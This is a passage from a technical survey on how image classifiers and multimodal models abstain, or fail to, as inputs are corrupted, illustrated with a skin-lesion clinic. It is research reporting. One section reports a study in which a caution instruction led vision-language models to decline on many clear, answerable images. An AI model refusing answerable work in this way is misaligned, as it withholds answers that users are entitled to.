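Using the same photographs at every severity level prevents a harder batch from being mistaken for an effect of noise. It also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 photographs per level falls from 90% to 88%. If the two levels use different photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. If they use the same photographs, and 30 answers change from right to wrong while 10 change from wrong to right, the standard error is about 0.6 points.

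Matching also lets the experimenter follow single photographs. If noise changes a right answer to an abstention, the dermatologist has to spend some time on the photograph, but if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, the error reaches the patient. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, which turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames so that researchers can count how often the predicted label changes. An experimenter could count changes in the decision to abstain in the same way. If the system answers, abstains and answers again as the picture tilts by a few degrees, its decisions do not depend only on the evidence in the picture.

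#### A change that should not matter

The clinic could add grain only to the skin around each lesion, leaving the lesion and its border unchanged. If coverage falls as much as it does when grain covers the whole picture, the system is reacting to the grain itself, not to lost information about the lesion. Thulasidasan and colleagues' network would probably have failed this test, because it had learned to abstain on smudged images.

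Experiments on ImageNet-C also need a control of this kind, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. An image with added Gaussian noise therefore also has slight compression damage. To isolate the effect of the noise, the experimenter should compress the clean images in the same way.

#### When a careful person would abstain

ImageNet-C images keep the labels of the clean originals, even when little of the object is still visible. An error at severity 5 may therefore be one that any observer would make. Separating such errors from failures of the network requires showing the corrupted images to people who have not seen the originals and letting them answer "can't tell".

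The comparison has to check which photographs each side declines, because overall abstention rates can match even when the photographs differ. Suppose dermatologists decline 300 of 1,000 grainy photographs and the system also declines 300. If only 90 photographs are on both lists, the overlap is no more than expected by chance. The system answered 210 photographs that the dermatologists could not read and declined 210 that they could. The dermatologists' judgement is an imperfect standard, because a network may pick up patterns that people miss, but the disagreements show which photographs to examine.

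Testing abstention on pure noise requires no annotators, because the system should always abstain. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* tested 16 methods on images made of random pixel values. No method rejected every such image on all 20 image datasets. The best method on average, an ensemble, answered 15% of the random images when its threshold was set to answer 70% of normal ones, and 46% when it was set to answer 99%. However, pure noise is easy to judge, and a system that rejects it may still answer half-legible images that it should decline.

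### What a certified threshold promises

The test starts by setting a threshold on clean data. A developer who wants more than a good result on one sample can use a certified threshold, which comes with a statistical upper limit on the true error rate of the accepted answers.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, certified thresholds for a network that labelled 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ labelled calibration images, of which $k$ are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which so few errors would have only a small probability $\delta$:

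$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \delta$$

With a single rule chosen in advance, $\delta = 0.05$ would give 95% confidence. But Gogulapati compared 315 rules, combining five confidence scores, 21 possible thresholds for each score, and three sizes of calibration set. With so many rules, one may look safe by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 315, giving each rule a $\delta$ of about 0.00016, so that all 315 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence.

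With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target error rate, the best rule for the entropy score accepted 846 images and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. The corrected bound on the error rate was 4.03%, compared with about 2.7% without the correction. On the 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.8% and got 2.05% of those wrong. The error rate is well under the target because the bound has to allow for chance across all 315 rules.

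A certificate also needs enough data. Even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images to bring the corrected bound down to 5%. With only 250 images, entropy could still meet the target, at 70.8% coverage. Two other scores could not. One measured how far an image's features lay from the average for its predicted class, and the other combined that distance with entropy and softmax response. The combined score made 34 errors in its 5,000 most confident answers, while entropy made 8. At 90% coverage, they made nearly the same number of errors, 286 and 281.

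Gogulapati's procedure returns "not certified" when no rule qualifies. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* used Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier procedure, with a strict target for selective risk of one tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. On uncorrupted data, the worst method's selective risk averaged about three times the target, possibly because no threshold could meet the target on some datasets and the procedure returned its best attempt anyway.

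#### The certificate under noise

Gogulapati trained one network with one random seed, tested it only on clean images, and left testing on corrupted images with frozen thresholds to future work. The guarantee assumes that calibration and test images are drawn independently from the same source. Its 95% confidence level accounts for chance variation in the calibration sample, but not for the possibility that the camera will fail.

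Conformal prediction, a related method, has already been tested this way. It gives each input a set of labels, using calibration data to set a threshold so that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate. In that literature, "coverage" means this rate, not the share of inputs answered. An empty set counts as an abstention. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set thresholds on clean images and applied them to the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, where the guarantee no longer holds. With the same threshold, results at severity 5 varied by type of corruption. Low contrast left 75.7% of images with an empty set, and another 19% received only wrong labels. Elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the picture, left only 16.4% empty, but about 57% received only wrong labels.

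Sets can also grow under noise instead of emptying. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three families of models that match images to text, using a method that adds labels to the set until their combined probability is high enough. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, sets averaged between 146 and 271 labels. Even so, the share of sets containing the right label for the SigLIP family fell from 88.5% at severity 1 to 70% at severity 5, averaged over three corruptions. The target was 90%.

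A developer who has noisy inputs but no labels for them can recalibrate the threshold using the classifier's own predictions as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that prediction sets made this way tended to include the correct label more often than sets made with thresholds from clean data, provided the classifier was accurate on clean data. But the sets were also larger, especially on CIFAR-10-C at high severity. An experiment that includes this step tests the recalibration procedure as well as the original threshold, so it should report results with and without recalibration.

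### Noise on the score

Some robustness tests add noise to the confidence score rather than to the input. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this with language models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. After each token, a small added network reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops and abstains.

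Davidov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to these estimates. They took the lowest estimate reached on each problem and used the standard deviation of those values as the unit of noise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selective accuracy fell by about 1 to 2% with noise of one standard deviation and by 7 to 9% with two. The system was more sensitive to noise on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Abstention still improved accuracy at every noise level they tried.

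On GSM8K, the models answered 87 to 88% of problems correctly without abstaining, and selective accuracy reached 99% when they abstained on nine in ten. Abstaining at random would leave accuracy at 87 to 88%, so even an uninformative score would lower selective accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points. A loss of 7 to 9% is a large part of that maximum.

The experiment also reset the threshold at each noise level to keep the abstention rate constant, so it tested only the ranking. A fixed threshold might have done much worse. The system abstains as soon as one estimate falls below the threshold, so if each estimate receives independent noise, a long solution gives it many chances to abstain by accident. Over 100 tokens, the lowest noise value is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below zero.

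Noise added to the score leaves the problem, the reasoning and the answer unchanged. It is as likely to raise the score of a right answer as that of a wrong one, so at worst it makes the ranking random. Noise in the input can change both the answer and its score, which can make the ranking worse than random, with wrong answers above right ones. Davidov and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that the method tolerates a poorly trained estimator. Testing whether it tolerates noisy questions would require adding typos to the problems while keeping the estimator and the threshold frozen.

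## What happens to image classifiers as noise grows?

Image classifiers make more errors as corruption gets stronger. The clinic needs to know whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and whether its most confident answers are still right. Most experiments test only one of these.

### Calibration as severity rises

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five severities. They compared ordinary softmax scores with temperature scaling, fitted on clean validation images, and with methods that average over several sets of weights. One such method, the ensemble, averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs an image through one network several times, switching off different units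 at random each time, and averages the outputs. Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the outputs from weights sampled from those ranges.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption became more severe. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under weak corruption, but ensembles had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy under strong corruption. Temperature scaling was much better than leaving the softmax scores alone, but its calibration error still rose steeply with severity, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better.

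An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so it might do better only because it is bigger. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, which made them neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Doubling is a weak test of a tenfold difference, but they also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty, which suggests that size matters less than having several independent networks.

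Calibration error alone doesn't show whether the threshold or the ranking has failed. Suppose a network scores half of the clinic's blurred photographs at 0.9 and the other half at 0.7. If it gets 60% of the first half and 40% of the second right, its scores still rank the photographs usefully, but each half is off by 0.3, so the calibration error is 0.3. If the accuracies are swapped, the scores rank the photographs the wrong way round, but the halves are off by 0.5 and 0.1, which also average 0.3.

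One experiment comes closer to testing abstention. Ovadia and colleagues discarded predictions below various confidence thresholds and measured accuracy on the rest. Ensembles and dropout were more accurate among high-confidence answers, so a clinic with a fixed threshold would probably make fewer errors with either method. The improvement could come from more accurate labels, a better ranking of answers by confidence, or confidence scores that stay better calibrated, and this measure does not separate them.

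They also tested networks on handwritten digits that they had rotated or moved sideways. Accuracy fell in much the same way for every method, but the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, differed widely. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under large shifts. It gave high-confidence answers less often, and those answers were more often right. When given letters, which belonged to none of the networks' classes, most methods still gave highly confident answers.

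### Why a margin can rank better than a single logit

Liang and colleagues tested how well scores rank inputs instead of how well they are calibrated. They define coverage and selective risk over clean images, corrupted images and images from unknown classes together. If a classifier has a class for moles but none for burns, any label it gives a photograph of a burn counts as an error, while its label for a grainy photograph of a mole counts as an error only if it is wrong. The researchers looked for scores that work on networks trained by others, since users of large models often have no access to the training data.

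They propose the difference between the two largest logits as the confidence score:

$$s(x) = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

This difference is called the confidence margin. LeCun and colleagues used it in 1989 to reject handwritten characters. A second version, the geometric margin, divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector before taking the difference. The two margins performed similarly in most of the experiments.

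Liang and colleagues built a problem with four equally common classes to show how scores differ. Each class is a round cloud of points centred on one corner of a square, with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, and the best boundaries between the classes are the two axes. They used a linear classifier that always picks the most probable class. The following two points, chosen for illustration, show what happens in this example.

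| Score | Point A at (0.5, 0.5) | Point B at (1.5, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 98% | 62% |
| Margin | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Largest logit | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| Softmax response | 45% | 46% |

Point B is almost on a boundary, so the system should reject it before A. B's largest logit is high because B lies far from the centre of the square, but the logit of the class across the boundary is nearly as high, at 1.03. The margin measures the gap between these two logits, which the largest logit alone does not show. In this example, the margin equals the distance to the nearest boundary multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$.

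Softmax response also puts the two points in the wrong order, but for a different reason. The logits are too small for the softmax values to match the true probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 6.7 would correct the softmax values and put A first. The margin gives the right order at either scale, because scaling the logits multiplies every margin by the same factor. Liang and colleagues also proved that as the logits grow, the order given by softmax response approaches that given by the margin.

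With only two classes, softmax response always increases with the margin, so the two scores rank images in the same order. The margin would therefore make the same ranking mistakes as softmax response in the earlier example, where half the photographs were clean and half had noise 2. The margin helps when there are more than two classes and the logits are on the wrong scale, but it does not measure how noisy an image is.

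Liang and colleagues then added noise to the four clouds by moving each coordinate at random. With shifts of up to 0.5, most misclassified points were still close to a boundary, and the margin ranked the points better than the softmax scores did. With shifts of up to 2, the clouds mixed and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They consider this case less worrying because people would probably never deploy a classifier that performs so badly. But the clinic's classifier was good when it was deployed, and a failing camera could gradually make it perform that badly.

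### Corrupted photographs and pretrained networks

The main experiment used four networks that others had trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The most accurate, a large vision transformer called EVA, labels 88.8% of clean test photographs correctly, and the other three label about 86% correctly. Liang and colleagues tested the networks on 50,000 clean photographs, then on a pool that also contained 19 corrupted versions of each photograph, all at severity 3, so 95% of the images in the pool were corrupted.

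Besides the area under the full risk-coverage curve, they report the average selective risk over the most confident 10% of inputs. A perfect ranking would make this average zero for any network that classifies at least 10% of the images correctly, so errors there reflect poor ranking rather than low accuracy. Each cell in the table gives this average in per cent, first for clean photographs alone and then for clean and corrupted photographs pooled together.

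| Network | Margin | Softmax response | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 0.16 / 0.24 | 3.20 / 4.52 | 5.53 / 8.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.10 / 0.26 | 2.26 / 3.73 | 5.43 / 9.05 |
| VOLO | 0.31 / 0.46 | 1.31 / 1.33 | 4.92 / 6.32 |
| ResNeXt | 0.12 / 0.29 | 2.28 / 4.88 | 1.57 / 2.98 |

When the margin was used to rank answers, the most confident ones stayed reliable on all four networks, averaging fewer than five errors per thousand even with corrupted images included. Softmax response did much worse on EVA, but most of its average risk was already present on clean photographs, where it was 3.20%. Including corrupted photographs added 1.32 percentage points. Someone who tested only corrupted photographs could easily have attributed the whole ranking failure to noise.

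The proof about growing logits suggests that the scale of EVA's logits explains what went wrong. Multiplying them by a large enough number would bring the softmax order arbitrarily close to the margin order, removing nearly all the difference between the two columns. With 1,000 classes, a softmax value also depends on the 998 logits below the top two, and these affect it more when all the logits are close together. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, hardly changed the ranking on CIFAR-100. EVA's results show that scale can affect the ranking far more in another network, at least for its most confident answers.

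The margin's advantage shrinks as the system answers more inputs. Over the whole curve, EVA's average risk on the pool was 4.77% with the margin and 5.93% with softmax response. For VOLO, softmax response was slightly better, at 9.59% against 9.72%. The choice of score therefore matters most when a system answers only a small share of inputs, as in a clinic that refers most of its photographs.

Liang and colleagues report only curves and areas and leave the choice of threshold to future work, so their results do not show whether a fixed threshold fails. Scaling all the logits equally preserves the ranking of inputs by margin but changes the margins themselves. If blur halved every logit, it would halve every margin too, and a fixed threshold would reject many correct answers. They also tested only up to severity 3, so the experiment cannot show whether the margin keeps working at severities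 4 and 5.

#### Unknown objects

Liang and colleagues also mixed the clean photographs with 17,256 pictures of objects from outside the 1,000 classes. These made up about a quarter of the mixture, so EVA would get about 34% wrong if it answered everything. Average risk over the most confident 10% was 1.04% with the margin, 13.1% with softmax response and 21.1% with the largest logit. A score based on the distance to similar examples did almost as well as the margin here, at 1.18%, but did worse on clean and corrupted images.

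On a pool of clean, corrupted and unknown images, the margin had an average risk of 0.34%, compared with 5.21% for softmax response. This result mainly reflects the corrupted photographs, because unknown objects make up less than 2% of the pool, although including all three kinds of image makes this look like the most realistic test.

A good detector of unknown images can still be a poor basis for abstention. Liang and colleagues illustrated this by applying ViM to EVA with another collection of unknown objects. ViM is a score that measures how much of an image's features falls outside the main directions found in familiar data. With ViM, a familiar image had a 94.4% chance of scoring higher than an unknown one, compared with 76.5% with the margin. But selective risk rose as they made the ViM threshold stricter, whereas it fell with a stricter margin threshold. ViM was poor at separating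 the familiar images that EVA got right from those it got wrong.

#### New places instead of artificial noise

The margin had no such advantage on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on photographs from one set of locations, first on new photographs from those locations and then on a pool in which 84% came from other places. Average risk over the most confident 10% of photographs rose from 1.63% to 1.84% with the margin and fell from 1.45% to 1.38% with softmax response. Over the whole curve, average risk stayed at about 10% with both scores.

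The change of location hardly affected either ranking, and softmax response was slightly better among the safest answers. The largest logit did very badly in both tests, with average risks of 29.1% and 25.5% over the most confident 10%. It had beaten softmax response on ResNeXt, so a score that works well on one network may not work well on another. The iWildCam network was the leading entry on a benchmark designed around this kind of shift, which may explain why the new locations had so little effect.

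### Did a trained selector do better?

Liang and colleagues also trained SelectiveNet for 70% coverage and compared its selection head with scores computed from the same network's logits. On CIFAR-10, with and without corrupted images, the selection head ranked about as well as the confidence margin and better than softmax response. On ImageNet, it ranked worse than both. The ImageNet result agrees with *Towards Better Selective Classification*, in which Feng, Ahmed and colleagues found that trained selectors do not outperform simple scores such as softmax response. The selector, trained on clean images, had no dependable advantage on corrupted ones.

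Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, proposes training the selector on a different target, the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. If a lesion is a melanoma and the network outputs 0.84 for "mole" and 0.11 for "melanoma", the softmax response is 0.84 but the true-class probability is 0.11. With $K$ classes, the network must be right if the true-class probability is above $1/2$, because no other class can have a higher one. It must be wrong if the probability is below $1/K$, because some other class must have a higher one. Between those values, the network may be right or wrong.

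The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so Corbière trains a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate from the image the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the actual probability. This gives the selector a more precise training signal than SelectiveNet's loss does, because it reflects how far the classifier was from the right answer on each image. But like any selector trained only on sharp photographs, ConfidNet would learn nothing about how grain affects the classifier.

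Corbière also distinguishes uncertainty caused by confusion between classes from that caused by a lack of knowledge. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, so an even split between "mole" and "melanoma" could reflect either kind. An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. If all the plausible sets are close to an even split, the network has learned that such lesions are ambiguous. If they range from near-certainty of a mole to near-certainty of a melanoma, it has learned too little about such lesions. Corbière's measure, KLoS, uses the whole distribution to respond to both kinds of uncertainty.

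### Images that contain nothing

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* compares 18 methods on 44 datasets. Its test on random pixels covers 16 of the methods and uses fixed thresholds, which the researchers set beforehand on ordinary images.

The ensemble that was best on average at rejecting random images combined ten networks and used entropy as its confidence score. It answered 22% of those images, averaged over seven thresholds. The same networks came second, answering 35%, when their average softmax response was the score. On ordinary images, the softmax version had the best average rank for selective error at every coverage level, while the entropy version was significantly worse than the leaders at one or more levels. Even with good networks, the designer has to choose between rejecting more meaningless images and making fewer errors on ordinary ones.

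Trained selectors were not consistently better or worse than methods that put a threshold on confidence. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells, most methods answered nearly all the random images whatever the threshold. Only two methods rejected all of them: REG, a trained selector that uses a separate network to predict the classifier's loss on each image, and the entropy ensemble, which is not a trained selector.

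REG did well on random pixels but not on ordinary errors. On clean datasets with more than two classes, its selective error averaged 25.6% of the error from always guessing the most common class, whether it aimed to answer 99% or 70% of the images, so rejecting more images brought no improvement. With softmax response, going from 99% to 70% lowered the figure from 19.7% to 12.7%. A clinic that judged REG by its response to blank or scrambled pictures might choose a selector that could not identify the lesions its classifier got wrong.

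The random images also show the difference between threshold failure and ranking failure. On SVHN, most methods rejected nearly all of them once the threshold excluded at least 10% of normal images, so a developer who had started with a more lenient threshold could have solved most of the problem by raising it. On TissueMNIST, most methods still answered nearly all the random images at a threshold that excluded about 30% of normal ones. Those random images scored higher than the excluded normal images, so raising the threshold modestly would not have helped.

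*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* also includes a less extreme shift on three datasets. At the strictest threshold, 11 of the 16 methods answered fewer than 1% of the shifted images on MNIST and on SVHN. SelectiveNet answered none on SVHN at the two strictest thresholds. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble with softmax response did best, answering 5.7%. The entropy ensemble answered about 6%, and every other method answered more than 8%. The differences between datasets were at least as striking as those between kinds of selector.

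The researchers suggest that these methods work for images near a boundary between classes because they are designed to detect ambiguity. An image far from every boundary can look like a clear member of one class even if it shows nothing. This explanation fits Pearce and colleagues' experiments, where some unfamiliar images had features that matched a known class. The benchmark's researchers propose combining abstention for ambiguous inputs with a separate test for unfamiliar ones.

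### Does greater accuracy make abstention sturdier?

EVA offers some support for this idea. When Liang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, EVA's average risk over the whole curve, using the margin score, doubled from 2.39% to 4.77%. The average risk of the three less accurate networks rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.0, to more than 8%. A clinic that had to classify most of its photographs would clearly prefer EVA.

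But that area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. The most confident 10% gives a fairer comparison of ranking, and EVA had little advantage there. With the margin, its average risk on the pool was 0.24%, compared with 0.26% for ConvNeXt. With softmax response, VOLO had a much lower risk than EVA (1.33% against 4.52%), although VOLO was less accurate on clean photographs. The four networks also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

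The 2019 experiments also give no general reason to expect more reliable scores from a more capable network. Wider networks did not help under strong corruption, and variational inference had the worst accuracy on clean digits but gave the best probabilities on heavily altered ones. Large-scale pretraining has not made fixed thresholds safe either. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found that prediction sets from the SigLIP models contained the right label less often as corruption grew.

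Ranking declined least for the margin on moderately corrupted ImageNet photographs and for both the margin and softmax response at the new wildlife locations. In each case, the classifier was still right about most of the images. Its accuracy was at least 58%, since lower accuracy would have produced a larger area under the curve even with a perfect ranking. Many errors may then lie close to the boundaries between classes, where the margin is small. The four clouds show how this could change under stronger noise, as errors move far into the regions of other classes and get large margins too.

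The performance of ensembles also declined more gradually than that of single networks when Ovadia and colleagues applied fixed confidence thresholds. Separately trained networks may react differently to grain, and their disagreement lowers the averaged confidence. But if all ten networks learned from sharp photographs that rough texture means keratosis, grain could mislead them all in the same way.

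## Do multimodal models decline when their input is degraded?

Multimodal models take more than one kind of input, such as images, sound and text, and most answer in words. The most common are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model. The clinic could replace its network with one of these, show it each photograph and ask whether the lesion is a melanoma.

A multimodal model has more ways to abstain than an image classifier. A developer can add "unknown" to the permitted answers, or instruct the model to decline when the picture is unclear. The developer can also ignore anything the model writes about declining and reject answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. This score may be a number the model writes beside its answer (stated confidence) or the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens (token-level confidence). These methods can differ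 on whether to accept an answer about the same degraded picture.

### Fewer frames from the same video

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested a threshold on the model's stated confidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The questions were split evenly among what is visible, the order of events, and why or how something happened. The model received 15 to 18 still frames from each video and gave each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1.

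Ortiz then repeated the questions with the same threshold but only six evenly spaced frames per video. This is evidence loss, because the six frames are as sharp as before but anything that happened between them is missing. In a separate run, the model answered with a single letter. Ortiz rescaled the probabilities of the five letters to sum to 1 and took the largest as the token-level confidence, which amounts to softmax response over five options.

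| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at threshold 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Mean token-level confidence | 0.870 | 0.876 |

With about two thirds of the frames missing, mean stated confidence fell by only 3.3% and token-level confidence rose by 0.6%. The median stated confidence was 0.9 with and without the missing frames. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track the available evidence, and proposes that a model's confidence should not exceed the "warrant" by more than a small margin. The warrant is the best chance of being right that the evidence allows, and the experiment doesn't estimate it.

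Confidence should match the chance of being right, not the number of frames. Without a threshold, accuracy fell 3.8 percentage points, from 76.4% to 72.6%. Mean stated confidence over the same answers fell 3.2 points, from 0.818 to 0.786. The model was slightly overconfident to begin with and became only 0.6 points more so. No system can do better than the warrant allows, so the average warrant with six frames must be at least about 73%, apart from chance variation in the sample. These results don't justify a fall in confidence of two thirds, or even of a tenth.

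Ortiz acknowledges that removing frames may not remove a proportional amount of useful information, since one frame can show a coat's colour. The dog video that Ortiz uses is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. With six frames, the model wrongly described how one dog held another down, but its confidence was 0.70, below the threshold of 0.71, so the system would have abstained.

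At that threshold, the system gave 173 right answers and 18 wrong ones with all the frames, compared with 146 right and 15 wrong with six frames. Removing frames therefore mainly increased the number of questions left unanswered, which is how abstention should work when evidence is lost.

The stable selective risk hides a failure on questions about what is visible. Coverage on these questions stayed at 81% when the input was degraded, so the threshold did not make the model abstain more often. Wrong answers rose from 6 to 11, though five extra errors are weak evidence of a decline. On questions about causes and the order of events, coverage fell by 17 and 13 points, and the remaining answers were more often right.

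Token-level confidence also did worse in a harder test, in which all six frames came from one half of the video. Accuracy on the single-letter prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3% with the first half and 78.7% with the second. Mean token-level confidence went from 0.871 to 0.861 with the first half and 0.872 with the second. These results are stronger evidence than the main comparison that confidence does not depend on the evidence in the video, although with 300 questions a difference of four or five points could partly be due to chance.

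### An "unknown" option for noisy pictures

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested whether seven models whose weights anyone can download decline in words. They used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a particular object. They either mixed random noise into each picture until it was three quarters noise or removed the picture. In one version, the models could also answer "unknown".

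The table combines their results from the two versions. The accuracy figures come from the version without "unknown", where guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Chose "unknown", noise | Accuracy, noise | Chose "unknown", no picture | Accuracy, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 54% | 0% | 57% |
| Molmo-7B | 16% | 75% | 0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3% | 65% | 0% | 50% |
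| InternVL3-8B | 1% | 71% | 11% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 71% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 72% | 0% | 50% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma chose "unknown" for about four in five noisy pictures. They were the two least accurate models on those pictures, so declining often was reasonable. The other five got 65% to 75% right, so declining most of the questions would have lost many correct answers. But four of those five almost never declined, even though they got a quarter to a third of the questions wrong. The rates alone do not show whether the models chose "unknown" on the questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

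The models' behavior in the last two columns is harder to defend. Without a picture, every model was close to guessing, yet six of the seven never chose "unknown". Gemma declined to answer for 78% of the noisy pictures but never when the picture was missing. It may therefore be reacting to the look of noise rather than the lack of evidence, much as the network trained by Thulasidasan and colleagues abstained when it saw a smudge. This explanation is uncertain because a prompt with no picture also differs in other ways from a prompt with a noisy one.

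When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each picture instead, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time, but accuracy was still 76% to 81%. When they deleted three quarters of the tokens that represent the picture, two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy. As with the video frames, the amount of input removed is a poor measure of how much less confident a model should be.

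### An instruction to be cautious

A developer could try to increase abstention by changing the instruction. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three vision-language models to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible and otherwise to say they could not determine the answer. Gupta and Chakraborty call this a safety constraint, but it concerns uncertainty, not harmful requests.

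On undamaged pictures, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate from zero to 32% on one set of general image questions and to 56% on POPE. Phi-3-Vision's rate rose from 7% to 44% and from 6% to 36% on the same two sets, while LLaVA-v1.6 reached only 13% and 4%. (The published table labels values such as 0.32 as percentages, but they must be fractions, because each set has 2,000 questions and 0.03%, the smallest value, would be less than one question.) For Qwen3-VL and Phi-3-Vision, a few sentences of instruction changed coverage more than removing two thirds of the frames did in the video experiment.

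Gupta and Chakraborty argue that when the models decline to answer, the visual evidence remains available and the instruction overrides it. They blurred each picture heavily and measured how this changed the logit of the first token of the model's original reply. The blur still changed the logit when the model declined.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. When a model declines, the first token of its reply begins the refusal. If blur changes that token's logit, the refusal depends on the picture, but this doesn't show that the model had the right answer and withheld it. Gupta and Chakraborty also define an abstained question as one that the model answered under the ordinary instruction, correctly or not, so some of the lost answers may have been errors that the abstention instruction prevented.

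They also compared two common measures of uncertainty, entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. Both were much the same whether the models answered or declined. This may be partly because a model can be as certain about the first word of a refusal as about the first word of an answer. A developer could not have predicted these refusals by setting a threshold on either measure. Declining in words and declining by a score are separate mechanisms, so testing one under noise does not test the other.

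### Answers that survive every level of blur

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for answers that do not depend on visual detail. They showed three open models pictures from twelve sets of questions, first sharp and then at seven increasing levels of blur. At the strongest level, a person could no longer make out the outlines of objects. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level.

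| Model | Answers unchanged at every level | Change in accuracy, all answers | Change in accuracy, unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2% | −22.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | −28.4 points | +3.1 points |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48.1% | −12.4 points | +0.9 points |

Between 29% and 48% of answers stayed the same through all the blur, and these answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to sharp pictures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model can score well on these tests without using much of the detail in the pictures. They accept that an unchanged answer can be justified if the blurred picture still contains enough evidence. LLaVA lost the least accuracy, but they suggest that this may be because it used the pictures less.

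Their most striking example has another possible explanation. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right. A model that relies entirely on the picture would produce nearly the same figures if it answered "no" whenever it couldn't detect the object. Its original "no" answers, about half of the total, would stay the same and be as accurate as before. Its "yes" answers would turn into "no", and overall accuracy would fall to about half.

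Zhou and colleagues point out that on a yes-or-no question, a random guesser would match its original answer at all seven levels less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes a new guess at each level. The models in this experiment always gave their most probable answer, so a model that defaulted to "no" would give the same answer at every level.

Neither explanation makes the behaviour safe. At the strongest blur, a default "no" is indistinguishable from a "no" based on the image. If the clinic asked about melanoma, it would send the patient home because of a default "no" on an unreadable photograph.

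In other cases the answer clearly comes from association. Asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur, but its explanations shifted from describing the picture to stating that cows commonly eat hay. The correct answer was grains, so the model was wrong from the start.

### When video, sound and text disagree

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that accept video, sound and text together. In each undamaged item, all three channels present the same thing, such as a barking dog. In the other items, the researchers replaced one, two or all three channels with material about something else. Each item has a factual question with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The 255 questions each appear in eight versions, with both real and computer-generated recordings, for a total of 4,080 items.

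Human annotators identified what each channel showed and used a key to find which answer it supported. They abstained on about 98% of the items with all three channels replaced, on at most 4% of those with one original channel left, and never on the rest.

To compare a model with the annotators, Al Nazi and colleagues define an abstention calibration error (ACE). If $\text{Abs}_k$ is the model's abstention rate when $k$ channels have been replaced, and $\text{Abs}^*_k$ is the annotators' rate, then

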